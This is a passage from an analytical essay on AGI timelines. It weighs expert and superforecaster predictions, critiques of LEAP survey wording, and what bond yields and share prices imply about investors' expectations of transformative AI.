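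Sceptics and company leaders have mixed records as well. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 confident predictions for 2025 as correct, and expects no AGI in 2026 or 2027. Many of his predictions were that something would not happen within a year, and such predictions are usually right. Todd notes that Marcus also dismissed a forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as "pure fantasy", but AI then made the kind of progress in mathematics that Schmidt had forecast.

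Todd thinks AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, so that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months. But in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), only one of five settled predictions was correct. One of the failures is Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The two accounts are compatible because the site picks the most publicized predictions and counts an event that comes a year late as a failure.

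### Why the dates are decades apart

Different definitions explain little of the gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project. For its 35–65% forecast, the AI Futures Project requires AI to beat top experts at virtually all mental tasks. This is a higher standard of skill than LEAP's 90th percentile, so other things equal, its date should be later than LEAP's. LEAP's conditions about price, public sale and agreement among the panel make LEAP's date later, but probably by years rather than decades. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and see the same data can reach very different conclusions.

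Whether forecasters expect AI to speed up its own development makes a much larger difference. Suppose AGI needs another 24 years of progress at the old pace, which would put it in 2050. If AI makes progress a constant 1.7 times as fast, AGI arrives after 14 years, in 2040. If the speed-up starts at 1.7 and doubles every year, the first three years bring 1.7 + 3.4 + 6.8 = 11.9 years of progress and the fourth brings 13.6 more, so AGI arrives in 2030. Two forecasters can therefore agree on how much progress AGI still needs and disagree by 20 years about when it will arrive.

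The groups also attract different people. The AI Futures Project is small, and people who already think AGI is near have more reason to join it. It also campaigns for a pause in AI development, which is more urgent if AGI is expected early. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), Kokotajlo reacted to the new forecast with fear, sadness and anger. He doesn't seem to want it to be right, but people can also exaggerate dangers they fear.

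LEAP has a broader membership. Of the 277 experts in its second wave, 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy research organisations, and fewer than half were computer scientists or worked in industry. This mix of experts can't be the whole explanation, because the superforecasters' date was only three years earlier than the experts'. However, superforecasters earned their reputation largely on political questions, where forecasts of little change often do well. Such forecasts are less likely to do well for a technology whose abilities double every few months.

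### How wording changes the answers

LEAP has also drawn criticism for a question about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* objects that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, write songs as good as a major label's, and run household robots that make coffee. Respondents had no option for little improvement in AI, so the choices may have led them to expect more progress than they otherwise would have.

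One of the survey's authors replied that respondents only had to choose the scenario that fitted best, even if they expected slower progress than any scenario described. Some forecasters thought that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Events have since weakened part of the criticism. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 would "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems", but AI had passed that point in mathematics by autumn 2026. The criticism still looks reasonable for household robots.

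A separate complaint was that the institute had presented predicted vote shares as probabilities. It first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the question had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The two can differ, since someone who expects 55 of 100 food critics to prefer one restaurant to another may be 90% sure that it will win the vote.

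After a blogger called titotal explained the error, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report in December 2025. It now says the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute made the same correction to its launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The mistake does not affect the 2050 date, because that question asked directly for the probability that most of the panel would agree.

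Summaries of forecasts can mislead even when the question is sound. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that a LEAP blog post made the forecasters sound more confident in AI than the full report did. Sarma and colleagues find that wording alone can move AGI dates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition of AGI stays the same. The three-year gap between LEAP's experts and superforecasters is therefore too small to mean much, but a wording effect of 10 to 15 years cannot account for the difference between a forecast of 2050 and one of 2027.

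### How much the forecasts should count

Forecasters base their AGI dates on test results, revenue and reports from AI companies. Someone who has already updated on that evidence would count it twice by also updating on the forecasts. The forecasts are more useful for choosing starting odds, which can then be adjusted for the forecasters' track records.

LEAP's record suggests that its date for AGI should be earlier, but how much earlier depends on which past errors are the best guide. Progress towards AGI would have to be more than four times as fast as the panel expected to move its median from 2050 to the end of 2031. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was too slow by about that much. In August 2025 he expected AI to reach 97% in 2030, and it reached 94% in just over a year. Forecasts of how much people would use AI at work were much closer, and forecasts of its effect on the economy were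 about right. LEAP's date could therefore be decades too late if AGI mostly needs more of the ability used to solve mathematical problems, but only a few years too late if it mostly needs the ability to do ordinary jobs without supervision.

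## What interest rates and share prices imply

Investors can lose money if they are wrong about AGI, while experts risk little except their reputations, so bond and share prices offer a check on the expert surveys. In early December 2026, bond prices showed no sign that investors expected AI to multiply economic growth within a few years. Prices are much weaker evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2031, because it could arrive without multiplying growth.

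### Why expected growth raises interest rates

In an online essay of January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates would be far higher if investors expected transformative AI soon. They meant AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, which is a claim about AI's effects more than its abilities. Their argument uses a standard formula from economics:

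r = ρ + θg

- r is the real interest rate, which is what lenders earn above inflation.
- ρ (rho) is how much people discount the future, because they are impatient or may not live to see it.
- θ (theta) is how strongly people prefer steady consumption to having little now and a lot later.
- g is the expected growth of consumption per year.

With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, growth of 10% gives 11%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Rates rise with expected growth because people who expect to be richer save less. The result depends heavily on θ, which economists cannot measure precisely. If θ is 2, growth of 2% gives a rate of 5%, and growth of 10% gives 21%.

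Fear of extinction would also raise rates, because people have less reason to save if they expect to die soon. Suppose a lender thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead next year. A $10 loan has to promise $20 back for the lender to expect $10, which is an interest rate of 100%. In the formula, a higher chance of death raises ρ. Some evidence that people behave this way comes from Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. But a disaster that people expect to survive, such as a war or a crash, gives them a reason to save more, which lowers rates.

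In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) tested the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked bonds and long-run economic forecasts from up to 89 countries. Real rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth. But investors can be wrong about growth. In January 2000, near the top of the dot-com boom, ten-year inflation-linked US bonds yielded more than 4%, but the American economy grew by less than 2% a year over the next decade.

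### What present rates rule out

The essay also estimated how much 30-year real interest rates would rise, depending on how likely investors thought transformative AI was. It assumed that transformative AI would have an 85% chance of raising economic growth to 30% a year and a 15% chance of killing everyone.

| Chance of transformative AI, as seen from early 2023 | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
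|---|---|
| 50% within five years | 13 points |
| 50% within ten years | 6.5 points |
| 45% within about 20 years | 3 points |
| 20% within about 20 years | 1.1 points |
| 10% within about 20 years | 0.5 points |

The US 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. By 3 December 2026 it had risen 1.7 points to 3.31%, according to Yicai's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026). If AI had caused the whole rise, the table would imply that investors saw roughly a 28% chance of transformative AI within about 20 years. But AI probably caused only part of it. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). A fifth of 1.7 points is 0.34 points, which corresponds to a chance below 10%.

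These calculations are evidence that investors don't expect growth of 30% a year, but AGI might raise growth much less. The earlier estimate was that AGI in wide use would add 3.6 percentage points to annual growth for ten years. Suppose investors see a 30% chance of AGI arriving at the end of 2031 and having that effect. A ten-year bond bought now would cover five years of faster growth, so expected average annual growth over its life would rise by 0.3 × 3.6 × 5/10, or 0.54 points. With θ at 1, the ten-year real rate would rise by about half a point, which other influences on rates could easily hide.

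Halperin accepts a similar limit. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, he calls the 30-year real rate high but within historical norms. He thinks rates rule out 30% growth any time soon, but that 5% growth would be hard to detect in them.

### Deficits, borrowing and the autumn's results

*Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the rise in ten-year US yields in 2026 was in real rates. The theory predicts this if investors expect faster growth, and *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) quotes a JPMorgan Private Bank strategist who thinks they may. But real rates also rise when many borrowers compete for the same savings. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar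 companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, about double the total for 2025. The US government also ran a deficit of about 6% of GDP, or $1.9 trillion. Investors also expected central banks to raise rates, and by December they were fully pricing in a Federal Reserve increase that month.

Economists have tried to separate these causes by studying sharp falls in AI shares, but their conclusions conflict. When AI shares fell on 15 October, ten-year yields fell by 0.09 points despite unexpectedly high inflation figures. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) attributes the fall in yields to doubts about the AI investment boom. AI shares fell again three weeks later, but *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) finds that the yields investors expected for the more distant future did not fall with them, and blames government debt.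 Each case covers only a few days, so neither explanation is secure.

Bond investors showed no visible reaction to the autumn's most famous AI result, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came out on 20 November. The ten-year real yield was 2.92% on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). On 3 December it was 2.93%. The yield had risen before the proof, from 2.63% on 6 November, but lower expected inflation may explain much of that rise. 金融界's *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026) reports that the inflation rate implied by ten-year bonds fell from 2.36% to 2.15% during November. If ordinary yields stay the same while expected inflation falls by 0.2 points, real yields rise by 0.2 points without anyone expecting faster growth.

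### What bonds did when new models came out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors expected AI to speed up growth, the formula predicts that impressive releases would raise yields. Yields fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks after a release.

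Many other events move bonds, so the economists repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates. For the period from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, a change as large as the one they found would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after adjusting for the number of bonds tested. With 30 trading days on each side, it would occur by chance 13% of the time.

Andrews and Farboodi also divided the releases by whether the median date for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved earlier or later. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. Around the 13 where it moved later, yields did not show the rise we would expect if they simply tracked the forecasts. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open models, which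 anyone could download.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but they cannot say what investors expect it to do. In a simple version of their model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 percentage points. They find the size of these changes surprising and some of the model's assumptions implausible. Alternatively, AI news may make rich shareholders richer, and they may save much of the gain in safe bonds. Investors might also expect faster growth to make government debt safer, but the cost of insuring against a US default changed little.

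This result is good evidence that AI news affects bond yields, but not that the effect lasts. Thirty permanent falls of 0.1 percentage points would have lowered yields by three points, yet long-term yields were higher at the end of 2025 than in November 2022. Either the falls faded or something else pushed yields up by more.

### Four objections to using interest rates

The most damaging objection to the original argument is that a few owners may receive most of the gains. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save more, even if the whole economy is about to boom. Caleb Maresca of New York University modeled this in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Chow and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that rich people's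 wishes have more influence on bond prices, and that growth of 30% would have to benefit nearly everyone. Their answer is stronger for growth of 30% than for 11%. Maresca's conclusion also depends on his assumptions. In an earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), he found that a race to own capital before AI arrives could raise rates.

New products could also weaken the link. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of growth on saving depends on what growth lets people buy. Someone who expects ten times as much food has little reason to save for it, but someone who expects to be able to buy 20 extra years of healthy life has a very good reason to save.

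A third objection is that few traders can hold a bet for decades. A fund of long inflation-linked bonds loses about 20% of its value when real rates rise by one percentage point, so betting against it can be very profitable. But if rates first fall by a point, the trader loses about as much, and clients or lenders may force them to close the bet before it pays off. This objection is weaker for AGI by 2031 than for AGI by 2050, because the bet needs to last only five years and pays off as soon as other investors change their minds. A trader who made this bet at the end of 2022 would have seen such bonds fall by about a third, before costs, though probably not because of AI.

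Some investors may never have seriously considered AGI. Chow and colleagues reply that mispricing on this scale would leave about $1 trillion to be made in US government bonds alone, which should attract investors who have. This is a good reason to think investors would not overlook AGI if it were nearly certain. The argument is weaker if the chance of AGI is 20% or 30%, because that would justify only a small change in rates and offer a modest profit.

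### What share prices can and cannot reveal

A share's price reflects the profits that investors expect and the return they demand for waiting. If profits grow at a steady rate for ever, a simple formula applies:

price ÷ yearly profit = 1 ÷ (required return − profit growth)

Chow and colleagues consider share prices a poor gauge of expectations about AI, because AGI could raise both profit growth, which lifts share prices, and interest rates, which lower them. For example, a company with a required return of 9% and profit growth of 5% is worth 25 times its yearly profit. If AGI raises growth by three points and θ is 1, interest rates also rise by three points and the company is still worth 25 times its profit. If θ is 2, rates rise by six points and the company is worth only about 14 times its profit. Andrews and Farboodi found little reaction to model releases in either the S&P 500 index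 of large American companies or Nvidia's shares.

High valuations of AI companies show that investors expect large profits, but not whether they expect them to come from advertising or automated research, since a dollar of profit is worth the same to a shareholder either way. The table shows the yearly revenue that would justify two valuations, assuming for illustration that a company is worth 25 times its profit and keeps 30% of its revenue as profit.

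| Company's value | Revenue needed | Share of world advertising | Share of business software outside China | Share of world pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $133 billion | 12% | 9% | 0.2% |
| $5 trillion | $667 billion | 61% | 44% | 1.1% |

An AI laboratory worth $1 trillion would need good profit margins and about twice the revenue Anthropic was earning in the third quarter of 2026. Investors could expect that from coding tools and other business software without expecting AGI. A value of $5 trillion would be harder to justify unless AI did a lot of paid work, but it still would not require AGI.

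Advertising companies such as Meta and Alphabet need less from AI because they already make large profits. Their valuations could rest on AI keeping people online for longer and choosing advertisements better. Alphabet's share price is especially hard to interpret because the company also owns Google DeepMind and part of Anthropic. The valuations of business software companies depend on customers continuing to pay for their programs. AGI could undermine that by replacing the staff who use the software or by writing cheaper alternatives. High software valuations are mild evidence that investors do not expect AGI soon, but a fall could simply mean that they expect better coding tools.

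Chip makers are paid when data centres are built, whether or not they later make money. Chip makers' share prices therefore mostly reflect how long investors expect the building to continue. Yardeni cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that data-centre operators need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn a healthy return, but will receive only $3.6 trillion. If Gartner is right, a chip maker could earn enormous profits from customers who lose money. Lenders already feared default in October, when bonds of the data-centre company CoreWeave fell below 80 cents on the dollar. Building too much could cause defaults even if AGI is near.

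### Prices compared with expert opinion

Bond prices are better evidence about explosive growth than surveys of experts, because investors have a lot of money at stake and can act on new information within minutes. Surveys are more useful for judging when AGI will arrive, despite their errors, because respondents estimate the date directly. The two sources also conflict less than they seem to, since real rates near 3% are compatible with the LEAP panel's median forecast of 5% growth in 2050. The panel made that forecast on the assumption that AI would match the best people by 2030.

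Suppose real rates this low are 90% likely under the normal technology view and 80% likely if AGI arrives by 2031. The likelihood ratio is about 0.89, which lowers a 33% chance of AGI to about 31%. Low rates are much stronger evidence against growth of 30% a year by 2031. If rates this low are 30% likely when such growth is coming, the ratio is one third, which lowers a 10% chance of that growth to about 4%.
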